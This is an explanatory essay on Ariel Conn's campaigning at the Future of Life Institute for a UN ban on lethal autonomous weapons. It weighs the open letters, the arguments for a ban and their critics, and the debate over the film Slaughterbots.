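# Ariel Conn's campaigning against lethal autonomous weapons at the Future of Life Institute

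## Who is Ariel Conn, and what part did she play in the campaign?

Ariel Conn is a science communicator who campaigned for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack people without a human making the final decision. She did this as director of communications and outreach at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. She wrote articles and interviewed specialists for FLI's podcast. In August 2018 and March 2019, she spoke for the institute at the United Nations in Geneva, where governments were arguing over whether to negotiate a treaty.

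Ariel Conn worked at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) from 2015 to 2019, according to *Ariel Conn*, a short staff biography on its site. In a longer FLI profile, also titled *Ariel Conn*, she recalls taking a degree in English, working in advertising and marketing, then returning for degrees in physics and geophysics and studying earthquakes for a couple of years before she settled on science communication. At the end of 2016 she introduced herself in an FLI recording as Director of Media and Communications; the profile gives a longer title that ends in "Weapons Policy Advisor". Doha Debates' speaker biography, *Ariel Conn*, describes her as focusing on US Department of Defense policy and the UN talks.

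Conn now leads a research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems at the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, according to *GC REAIM Expert*, a profile by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. She also co-founded the organisation Tango Futures and is its president, according to *Ariel Conn*, a profile by GESDA in Geneva.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Conn began the interviews in her podcast for the Future of Life Institute, *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (July 2018), by asking Paul Scharre to define autonomous weapons. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on policy for such weapons at the Pentagon, called this "sort of the million-dollar question". At the UN he had watched people talk past each other because some had the Terminator in mind and others "a Roomba with a gun on it". He defines an autonomous weapon as one that searches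 for targets, identifies them, decides whether to attack, and carries out the attack, all without help, regardless of how intelligent it is.

Homing missiles and torpedoes do only part of this. The first ones, German torpedoes of the Second World War, carried microphones and steered towards the loudest propeller noise. A submarine crew detected a ship and chose to fire at it, and the torpedo then found its own way over the last stretch. Scharre calls such weapons semi-autonomous. The weapons in dispute, he said, would search a wide area for an enemy whom nobody had yet located, and attack without radioing back for approval. He therefore disagreed with people who cite homing weapons as proof that autonomous weapons have existed for decades and that the concern about them is unfounded.

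A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person elsewhere makes the targeting decisions.

The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* describes Israel's Harpy, which can circle over an area for several hours, searching for enemy radars to destroy. In its autonomous mode, it performs every function on Scharre's list. It targets radars rather than people, although Scharre told Conn that anyone standing beside the radar would probably die. So the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, but not a lethal autonomous weapon if that term means one that picks out people. The AI researcher Stuart Russell draws a similar line in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), where he excludes missile defences as "autonomous but not lethal" because they shoot at missiles. A machine that targets people also has a much harder job than one that targets radars,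 because radars give off a recognisable signal, while fighters in many modern wars wear no uniform and are hard to tell from civilians. In 2018 Scharre knew of no one who had used the Harpy in combat in its fully autonomous mode.

There is no natural place to draw a legal line between the homing missile and the Harpy. Scharre asked Conn to imagine a missile that searches for a tank for one minute within one kilometre. The person who fires it still controls what it hits. A missile that searches for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres is a different kind of weapon, but Scharre could not name a single cutoff between the two, since the right one would differ for tanks in a city and ships on the high seas.

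Much of the UN debate therefore concerns a looser standard, "meaningful human control", a phrase that Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined. It requires a person to keep real control over each use of force. Switching the weapon on would hardly be enough, because the machine then acts on information from its camera that, as Russell points out, the operator did not have at launch. The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

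### The treaty and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, explains how it works in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The CCW is a framework convention with five protocols, and its members can add more. Protocol IV bans blinding lasers, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cite it as a precedent. The members held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and moved to a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, in 2017.

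The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal, even one to start negotiating, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority. Kane thought the consensus rule mattered a good deal to the states that chose the CCW for the subject, and she expected opponents of a treaty to resist any move to the Assembly, where they would lose control of the issue.

In August 2018, 26 states wanted a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiating any new law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Sixth International Meeting on Killer Robots Opens at UN Geneva* (2018). Any one of those five could have blocked a new law in the CCW, so campaigners gained little there by winning over a majority of governments unless the objectors also changed their position. This makes Conn's attention to the US Department of Defense look sensible.

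### The open letters of 2015 and 2017

FLI's standing in these talks rested largely on two letters. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the first on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. In this letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the signatories argued that a military AI arms race would end in cheap weapons within anyone's reach, and they called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria, and expressly excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

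The word "offensive" narrows the letter's request considerably. When the philosopher Jai Galliott objected that navies already use such weapons, naming the Phalanx gun system on Australian warships, Walsh replied in The Conversation that the Phalanx is defensive and that "We have nothing against defensive weapons." But the letter gives no test for telling the two apart. In the same reply, Walsh cited the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the Korean demilitarised zone with an automatic mode, as proof that robots can already kill without human intervention. A gun that guards a border is defensive on most readings, so it is unclear whether the ban he was defending would have covered it.

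The number of signatures depends on the date. At the launch, FLI president Max Tegmark counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The total had passed 20,000 by 6 November 2015, when Conn urged readers to add their names (Conn, 2015, *From CNN*). After that it grew slowly. Russell gives 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others in 2022, and the counter on FLI's page has since reached 34,378. Researchers make up roughly one in seven of the names, so a press report that attributes the whole total to "AI experts" overstates their number.

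In its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the Future of Life Institute credits the letter with having contributed to the UN decision to set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The letter may have contributed, but at most it helped along a proposal that diplomats already had before them. Kane recounts that about a dozen participants had urged the CCW to create such a group at its meeting of April 2015, three months before the letter's launch in Buenos Aires.

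The second letter came from company founders, and here Conn has a definite role: she wrote FLI's announcement. In Conn (2017), *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, she reported that founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies in 26 countries had signed, among them Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. She named Walsh as the organiser. He released it in Melbourne in August 2017 to coincide with the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts, which the UN had just called off because some states had not paid their contributions. (Kane names Brazil as apparently the main debtor, with nothing paid since 2010.)

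Conn wrote in her headline and opening that the founders were calling for a ban, but their letter is more cautiously worded. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders ask states to work at "finding means to prevent an arms race in these weapons" and to protect civilians from their misuse. They implore the treaty's members to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but never use the word "ban". Many of the signatories did want a ban, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed as founder of Element AI, told FLI that the world should handle these weapons as it had biological and chemical ones. But a founder could sign the letter while preferring another remedy, and Conn's summary hid that.

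The counts for this letter vary as well. Kane gives 116 signers, FLI's November 2017 newsletter gives over 130 leaders, and FLI told the UN in August 2018 that it spoke for 137. Some of the difference comes from late additions. Geoffrey Hinton, whom FLI now lists, is missing from an earlier version of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* preserved in Dutch official papers. The rest probably comes from counting people in some cases and companies in others, since several entries name two or three founders of one firm.

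### What Conn did and what others did

Conn's most visible appearance came in the last week of August 2018, when she sat on a panel at a side event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that had been pressing for a ban since 2013. The coalition's programme listed her as presenting FLI's pledge, whose signers promise not to take part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons. Later that week she read a statement to the delegates on FLI's behalf, according to *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018). Earlier in the month she had helped to organise and moderate a two-day meeting in Pretoria, where UN delegates from the region discussed autonomous weapons and the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

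Most of what Conn read out in Geneva was other people's writing. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018) contains the whole 2015 letter, a few sentences from the founders' letter, and a short passage on the pledge. The new material is the framing, in which Conn told delegates that nearly 4,000 researchers had called on the UN to move towards negotiating a "legally binding instrument", meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. The 2015 letter asks for a ban and never mentions the UN. Conn's wording was a fair way to put that request in diplomatic terms, though the researchers had not signed it. Her phrase "137 CEOs" was less accurate still, because the founders' list includes chief scientists and chief technology officers.

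The March 2019 statement is entirely FLI's own argument, and it deals with the unreliability of image recognition and people's tendency to trust machines too much. Kumar (2019), in *FLI March, 2019 Newsletter*, names Conn as its presenter, but the web version, Gronlund (2019), *2019 Statement to the United Nations in Support of a Ban*, carries Kirsten Gronlund's byline. Neither source shows who drafted it, so the reasoning is best attributed to FLI, with Conn as the speaker. On the same trip, she showed delegates a video in which AI researchers argued for a ban, ran a workshop for campaigners, and recorded a podcast with a physician, a lawyer and two human rights specialists.

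The 2015 letter was not Conn's project. Russell writes that he initiated the petition, Walsh says he helped to instigate and publish it, and Tegmark says that FLI "helped organize" it. FLI hosted the letter and checked the signatures, with Tegmark as the contact for administrative questions. None of the three men says Conn took part, and she did not claim to have. In her post that November, she credited Walsh with helping to release the letter.

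Russell says he had the idea for *Slaughterbots*, FLI's 2017 film about swarms of tiny killer drones, and that FLI supplied funding. He also presented the film in Geneva. Conn did not originate the film, but when Scharre criticised it, she signed a point-by-point reply with Russell, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Scharre thanked all four for the reply in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

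The explanatory work was certainly Conn's own. She had been interviewing specialists on the subject since at least November 2016, when she spoke to the philosopher Peter Asaro and to Heather Roff, who had compiled a database of weapons with autonomous functions, for the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016). She was open about her own views and let critics give theirs. In the July 2018 podcast, she told Scharre, who had attacked her institute's film a few months before, that she personally supported a ban and thought it "a really complicated issue", and then asked for his view.

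## What reasons did Conn give for a ban, and how well do they hold?

Conn set out her reasons for a ban in *The Risks Posed By Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018), an article for Metro, and returned to them in *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the Future of Life Institute podcast from her trip to Geneva that year. In the article, she lists only what could go wrong if armies build lethal autonomous weapons, and does not claim that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

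That claim came mainly from her podcast guests: Emilia Javorsky, a physician who had just founded Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons; Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom; Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International; and Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School. Conn also read from a list of arguments that FLI had compiled, so some of the wording in the podcast is the institute's.

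### An arms race

Conn called an arms race "perhaps the greatest risk". She argued that lethal autonomous weapons could become the most powerful weapons the world has seen. If one country began a substantial programme, or its rivals merely believed it had, those rivals would start their own. Governments and AI labs would then feel pressure to take shortcuts on safety, including the testing and verification that governments now promise. This would make every other danger on her list more likely, "if not inevitable". She concluded that states must prevent the race from starting.

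Conn ranks an arms race so high because it multiplies the other risks, so the argument depends on how serious those risks are. If hacked or faulty weapons turned out to be a minor problem, a race that produced more of them would matter less.

If suspicion of rivals alone can start an arms race, as Conn assumes, a treaty banning the weapons has to remove that suspicion. That is difficult because the same software can serve civilian and military ends. The ethicist Patrick Lin, who sympathised with a ban but found it hard to imagine one working, said in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* (2015), "It's a short hop from innocent research to weaponization." Conn does not explain how inspectors would tell civilian uses from military ones.

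The race now looks well under way. In 2022 Russell counted more than a dozen nations working on highly capable versions of these weapons. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), armed forces and defence companies had begun to deploy a new generation of AI-guided weapons.

It is harder to establish whether safety has suffered. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, see a "move fast and break things" logic behind the technology and complain that its promoters invoke great-power competition to silence critics. Conn predicted this pressure, but Schwarz and Renic name no state that dropped a test to keep up. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so they are not neutral observers. States also have a legal duty to check whether a new weapon would break the law, under Article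 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), insists that states must not leave this check to the companies that profit. Conn would presumably answer that a government in a hurry will do the check badly.

### Cheap materials and the black market

Conn's second worry was that the weapons would spread. She argued that the materials are cheap and easy to obtain, so military powers could mass-produce the weapons, making their spread more likely. She quoted the 2015 open letter, which said they would reach the black market and, from there, terrorists, dictators and warlords, and become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Javorsky made the same argument in the podcast and thought it unrealistic to expect small, cheap weapons to stay in military hands. Conn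 added that the weapons could also spread without smuggling if someone downloaded the software onto an ordinary drone.

The Kalashnikov comparison is weaker than it looks. The University of Oxford's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* points out that small wars are fought with Kalashnikovs rather than American M16s largely for geopolitical reasons. The Soviet Union armed the insurgents it favoured, and after its collapse the rifles turned up in failed states and dictatorships. On this account, a low price lets a state make many weapons, but who receives them depends on politics, and the right response is serious arms control at home and abroad.

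Libya gives reason to doubt that response, because an existing control failed there. Russell notes that Turkish-made Kargu drones operated in the country in 2020 despite a complete UN arms embargo. The manufacturer had ties to the Turkish government, so the case also fits the Oxford point about geopolitics quite well.

The risk that people could download the software only weakly supports Conn's call for a ban, because a treaty that binds governments and arms makers would not stop a person with a hobby drone and a copy of the software. At best, it would leave less military software to leak. Walsh claims that a ban also creates a stigma, which limits how much anyone uses the weapon even where states breach the ban or refuse to join it, as with chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions.

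### Assassination, persecution and the soldier who refuses

The argument that affected Conn most was that these weapons would make political murder and ethnic cleansing easier, which she called "dystopian uses". If lethal drones with GPS and face recognition become as small and cheap as smartphones, anyone could kill a chosen person anonymously and at no personal risk. Conn believed that the victim would have no defence, though critics of FLI's film dispute this. And if machines do whatever their programmers told them to do, they won't refuse a monstrous order as a human soldier might. She read much of this from FLI's list.

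When asked for the one argument that had moved her to act, Javorsky chose the ability to "selectively target groups of people at scale". Acheson thought bias in the software could cause the same thing by accident. She said that all men of military age already tend to be treated as militants in drone strikes, and that face recognition might misread the expressions of autistic people.

Abdul Rahim applied the argument to policing. Human rights law lets police kill only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, a much stricter standard than the law of war, and officers must try milder measures first. She thought machines would handle this escalation badly. Her examples were a drone that fires pepper balls at crowds and the Israeli drones that released tear gas over protesters at the Gaza border. People controlled all of these remotely, so they are evidence only that police and armies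 want machines for crowd control. Her legal point is stronger. The CCW covers only armed conflict, so even a complete ban under that treaty could leave police free to use autonomous weapons.

Heller disputes the idea that human compassion restrains war. He argues that when soldiers spare people they may lawfully kill, the unintended results are more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it, and that soldiers who feel compassion also feel fear and hatred. But his argument concerns lawful killing, while Conn was talking about a soldier who refuses to commit a crime. A machine that can follow the law perfectly will not stop a commander who wants a massacre, because that commander will not program it to follow the law.

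Conn needed evidence of how often soldiers refuse, but she offered none. Even Schwarz and Renic, who share her fears, accept that history is full of human cruelty in war. Refusal is an unreliable check, though a force of machines would not have it.

### Hacking and mistaken targets

In her article, Conn warned that enemies could hack the weapons and that they might be less "smart" than people think and kill civilians by mistake. In the podcast, she added that these systems process information and suggest options faster than people can follow, so a human partner may be unable to catch the mistake. Together these points lead to her conclusion that commanders would lose control.

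The risk of hacking is a weak reason for a ban on its own. Military planners already take it seriously, as Russell says, and could respond with better security. Critics have disputed the claim about mistakes much more strongly.

Days after the 2015 letter, the journalist Evan Ackerman argued in IEEE Spectrum that armed robots might kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. In passages quoted by Gizmodo, he said a robot could follow rules of engagement by checking whether a person has a weapon, has pointed it or has fired it. He compared this to self-driving cars, which he said we would accept even if they were only 5 percent safer than human drivers. If armed robots can reduce casualties, he asked, "aren't we then ethically obligated to develop them?" The roboticist Ron Arkin was more guarded, saying in Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015)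 that he was not averse to a ban but wanted research to continue because such systems might reduce civilian casualties.

Ackerman's checks suit a robot facing an armed attacker. A weapon that searches for people has to assess someone who has not fired at anything and whose gun may be a toy. Heller, who otherwise defends autonomous weapons, accepts that the case of two boys with toy guns needs human judgement.

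Walsh and Russell both thought the critics had focused on the wrong issue. In his reply to the philosopher Galliott, Walsh complained that Galliott never said where an arms race would end. Russell later answered more precisely that the civilian-protection argument assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and in less clear-cut situations, civilian deaths could rise even though each attack is more accurate. In a hypothetical example, if a weapon halves the civilian deaths per attack but commanders launch three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths rise by half.

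Conn supplied the missing premise in the podcast, saying that a country will go to war more easily if it does not risk its own soldiers. Kyle Bogosian, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles. He expects robots to do more good in wars of national security and more harm in foreign interventions, and sees no clear case that total casualties would rise. Russell shows that accuracy cannot settle the matter, but nobody in this exchange shows that deaths would increase.

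A drone can be accurate enough for a murderer but much too inaccurate for an army that means to obey the law. Conn's list can therefore include both an assassin's drone, which has to recognise its victim, and a faulty drone, which fails to, although the two may seem contradictory. Russell says that by military standards a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough, and a worried commander can send three. If failures are independent, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one of the three succeeds. But if every failure is a strike on the wrong person, the average number of wrong strikes rises from 0.2 with one drone to 0.6 with three.

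### Comparing machines with soldiers

Heller and his critics argued over the comparison between autonomous weapons and human soldiers in the Harvard National Security Journal in 2025. Under his test, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it proves that the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities they may need decades or never pass.

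Heller rests much of his case on human weakness. Soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to bias, and no training exercise can reproduce a real fear of death. A machine can train on far more situations. He also thinks the law mostly requires judgements about visible things, such as whether someone wears a uniform or has raised his hands, which a machine might learn to recognise.

Schwarz and Renic reply that he compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. They traced his accuracy figure of 94.78% for object recognition to a company's own material, and his "nearly 95%" for spotting weapons to a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is strong evidence of accuracy on a battlefield. Marta Bo, a third participant, doubted that anyone has good enough statistics on human targeting errors to make the comparison.

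Heller concedes that machines may not be better at these tasks now, and says he will become a "card-carrying member" of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if they never improve enough. His critics are right about the figures, but this does not refute him, because his claim is conditional on future improvement. Conn's point about mistaken targets therefore becomes a weaker reason for a permanent ban with every improvement in the technology. Still, Heller's test gives the least support to the weapons she was worried about. He is most hopeful about air and sea battles, which are mainly fought against ships and aircraft, whereas lethal autonomous weapons pick out people, often among civilians.

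### If the world cannot agree on this

Javorsky raised the next argument in the podcast, and Conn developed it for AI researchers. AI systems will have to work for people with different values, so the world needs some agreement on how AI should behave. Agreeing that AI should not kill people looks like an easy place to start. Conn said that if we cannot agree on that, it is unclear how we could agree on bias, discrimination and everything else.

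A commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that states should find it easier to agree on civilian AI or supercomputing, because defence companies have an interest in autonomous weapons and national security is a powerful political force. The commenter also doubted that the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, offered many lessons for coordinating on advanced AI. The post's author replied that the treaty banning biological weapons is the better comparison. The author added that agreements on low-stakes matters would prove little, since the aim is to show that rival powers can agree on something their militaries care about.

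I think this reply supports the hope but not Conn's warning. If military AI is a hard case, a treaty would be very encouraging, but we would learn little about the easier cases from failing to get one. People can also oppose a ban without having different values. Heller says of himself and his critics that "Our disagreement is about means, not ends", and both sides want fewer civilian deaths.

### Whether a machine may decide who dies

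Javorsky based her moral argument on medicine. The American Medical Association had recently adopted a policy on "augmented intelligence", a term it chose to make clear that AI should assist a doctor's judgement, not replace it. She argued that it is absurd to insist on human judgement in healing but remove it from killing. Acheson and Abdul Rahim both objected mainly on grounds of human dignity. Abdul Rahim argued that because a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life, it must not decide to end one, even if it could somehow follow every rule.

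The medical analogy can support either a temporary case for human control or a permanent one. If doctors keep the final say because their judgement helps patients, the case lasts only as long as people do the job better than machines. Javorsky wanted a principle that holds however good the machine becomes.

Heller objects that any such principle would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. He grants that machines make unpredictable errors, but says soldiers and ordinary weapons make errors too, and asks of the difference, "Does that matter to a dead civilian?" Schwarz and Renic answer that their position does not depend on soldiers being good. They argue that only a human being can understand the moral meaning of killing, and that the laws of war were written for flawed people who can take responsibility for what they do. Data on accuracy will not settle this disagreement.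 The principle offers a reason for a permanent ban, which Conn's arguments about errors cannot provide, but people who count only casualties have no reason to accept it.

Docherty found no single argument decisive and preferred to use them together, because if engineers solved the legal problems, the threat to dignity would remain, and if someone answered the dignity objection, there would still be nobody to hold accountable for a war crime. Russell reported the standard reply on accountability, that the people who launch an attack are already liable for criminal intent or negligence. He also doubted that moral arguments alone would persuade the governments that matter, and appealed to their self-interest instead.

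### What happened on the battlefield

Conn wrote in September 2018 that "to date, no weapons exist that can specifically target people." This was probably wrong when she wrote it. Three years earlier, Walsh had cited a Samsung sentry robot that he said could kill a person up to four kilometres away unless that person clearly raised their hands. Conn's claim could be defended if it covered only weapons that move around in search of people, but she did not limit it that way. Her forecast that the technology would be ready for use against people "in just a few years, if not sooner" held up better.

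The main evidence for that again comes from Libya. According to Russell, a 2021 UN report found that Kargu drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. Russell takes this as autonomous use, but the quoted words alone could also describe drones flown by people, so they do not prove that the drones chose their own targets.

Accounts from 2025 still differ. Heller says Ukraine uses autonomous weapons as a direct replacement for soldiers, while Bo says most military AI works in teams with people. Heller's evidence is a New York Times report of a quadcopter that flew itself after it "locked onto its target". If a person picked the target, the quadcopter is closer to the homing torpedo than to what Scharre calls a lethal autonomous weapon.

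Schwarz and Renic likewise say that a person still signs off on the targets that systems such as the US military's Project Maven suggest, but they cite a rate of up to 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. Such systems fall outside the definition because of that sign-off, yet they are the kind of human-machine team Conn warned about in 2019, in which the person may have no meaningful control. Heller replies that people can also trust machines too little, and that a fast recommendation is a problem only if it is inaccurate.

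Javorsky made the boldest prediction, saying in the 2019 podcast that the world had to agree "by the end of this year" that lethal autonomous weapons are immoral, or the opportunity for prevention might be over. The world reached no such agreement. If Russell is right about Libya, the chance to act before anyone used the weapons ended about when she said it would. But a ban can still come after weapons have been used, as it did for chemical weapons and landmines, which Javorsky gave as examples. Walsh adds that China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the UN banned them, and that states have destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the Ottawa Treaty.

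## How realistic was the film Slaughterbots?

*Slaughterbots*, the film that FLI funded in 2017, had already brought Conn's worry about anonymous killing by small, cheap drones to a mass audience. It lasts just under eight minutes and tells two stories. In one, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, evades capture and fires an explosive charge into a mannequin's skull. He calls nuclear weapons obsolete and says $25 million buys enough of these "unstoppable" drones to kill half a city. In the other, unknown attackers use the drones to murder members of the US Congress and hundreds of students at the University of Edinburgh.

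Russell then appears as himself for about forty seconds. He says the film shows "the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have", and that letting machines choose to kill people would devastate security and freedom. Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, reports that Russell presented the film in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots event during that week's CCW meeting.

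Russell wanted a film because argument had failed. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he recalled a senior US defence official assuring him in all seriousness that there was no risk of Skynet, the malevolent computer system in the Terminator films. Nobody on Russell's side had been worried about that. He wrote a one-page outline, but the production company, Space Digital, replaced most of it and came up with the sales pitch. It also created every drone with computer graphics, including the one in the salesman's hand.

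The film therefore does not show that anyone could build the weapon. Many of Russell's AI colleagues nevertheless thought the pitch was real, which he takes as a sign of how far the technology had come, although the special effects may have been as much of a reason. The Russian ambassador, however, angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years, according to Russell (2022).

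### How many people saw it, and whether it changed their minds

FLI counted about 60 million views of the film by the end of April 2018, according to Davey (2018) in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication, puts the total at more than 70 million by the end of that year, and Russell gives about 75 million in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. A figure of 2 million from December 2017 probably covers only YouTube, whereas the count in *Drone Swarms* combines several platforms.

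These figures measure views, and a person can watch a film without changing their mind about a treaty. Russell noticed one definite effect: stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace pictures of Terminators in press articles about autonomous weapons. He also cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries favoured a ban, but their opinions may have come from the open letters, the news or no particular source. To credit the film, a researcher would have to compare people who had seen it with similar people who had not.

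In July 2018, when the film had been out for eight months, Scharre told Conn on the Future of Life Institute podcast that public pressure might come, but he didn't think anyone had seen it yet. He described waiting in a break room at CNN before an interview on FLI's latest letter. Someone asked what he was going on about, and he explained that some AI scientists had promised not to build killer robots. To many people, he said, this "just doesn't sound like a near-term problem".

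Opponents of a ban disliked the shock value that helped the film spread so widely. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* calls the film "sensationalist" and criticizes a "multimedia shock campaign" that included a website for the fictional arms company.

### Scharre's four assumptions

Scharre published the most detailed criticism in IEEE Spectrum on 22 December 2017. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), extracted on the site of his think tank, CNAS, he writes that the film "works great" as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He did not dispute that engineers could build such a drone, but he disputed the assumptions the filmmakers had to make about everyone else.

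Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes Scharre's list of the film's four assumptions: governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence against them will exist, governments will be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and the terrorists will be capable of large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

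The film's worldwide terrorist massacres require all four conditions. If each had a 50% chance of holding, independent of the others, all four would hold only about 6% of the time. But they are not independent, because weapons are easier to steal when governments make them by the million. The film's less extreme scenarios require fewer conditions. A government attack on a city would not require drones to leak to terrorists, and an assassination with a handful of drones would require neither mass production nor a large coordinated attack.

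Scharre was most scornful about the claim that nothing can stop the drones. He wrote that the US government was already developing defences against small drones, including gunfire, jamming, hacking and traps, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The filmmakers had anticipated barriers and showed larger drones blowing holes in walls to let the small ones through. Scharre's answer was to use several layers of defence.

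Russell had told Crowder earlier that month that the Pentagon had been trying to develop a defence for more than a decade. He knew of no effective countermeasure, though he said he knew nothing about classified work. The Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he suspected it would be little use against a big swarm. When Crowder suggested sending friendly swarms to fight hostile ones, Russell replied that they would have to be waiting almost everywhere someone might attack.

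The same difficulty applies to chicken wire. It can protect a room or building whose owner expects an attack, so a parliament might install it along with several other layers of defence, but it wouldn't protect students walking between lectures. Russell didn't fully endorse the salesman's word "unstoppable" either, and when asked whether he agreed with it, he began, "Well, of course, he would say that".

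Scharre also argued that nothing can keep the underlying technology from terrorists, because the means of turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon are "already too ubiquitous to stop". He compared this to terrorists who drive cars into crowds. This is compatible with his complaint that the filmmakers underrate governments' ability to keep weapons out of terrorists' hands, if the complaint is only about military-grade weapons in bulk. On that reading, Scharre expected terrorists to build a few crude drones themselves but not to acquire an arsenal.

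### The scalability argument

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied in the same magazine on 23 January 2018. They focused on whether the drones could be weapons of mass destruction, and wrote that they and many other experts "continue to find plausible" the idea that autonomous weapons can become "scalable" weapons of that kind. This claim is more careful than the salesman's. They also called the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer "wishful thinking".

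Their case depends on the scalability argument, that weapons needing no individual supervision let a few people launch an attack of any size. A group that wants to fly 10,000 remotely piloted drones at once has to find and train about 10,000 pilots, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. If the drones choose their own targets, the group needs only the drones. Russell told Crowder that once a machine can decide to kill, "you can have as much death as you want". He compares this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task as often as necessary.

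Russell thinks such weapons could be more dangerous than nuclear ones in some respects. A swarm could target the members of one ethnic group and leave the city's buildings intact for the attacker. Any use of a nuclear weapon crosses an obvious threshold because it can't be used on a small scale, but deaths from a swarm attack could rise gradually from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand, with no clear point at which other governments would feel bound to intervene.

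The scalability argument is sound up to a point, but FLI's campaign site overstates it. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* says the level of harm depends "solely on the quantity of Slaughterbots in your arsenal". Autonomy removes the need for pilots, but somebody still has to manufacture the drones, move them within reach, tell them whom to kill and get them past any defences. Very few organisations could do that for tens of thousands of weapons, and most of those are governments. The argument therefore depends heavily on Scharre's first assumption, that governments will choose to mass-produce these drones.

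Russell had already told Crowder that terrorists would find it easier to make autonomous weapons as time went by. But he conceded that anyone making only a few dozen "may as well have human pilots", who would be more effective for the time being. Autonomy becomes necessary, he said, at tens of thousands. To prevent production at that scale, he proposed that manufacturers check who their customers are and report unusually large orders, as with chemicals that can go into chemical weapons.

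The two sides in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* and *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* agreed more than the titles suggest. Both expected small attacks with improvised drones, and neither thought a treaty could prevent all of them. They disagreed about whether any government would build the arsenal.

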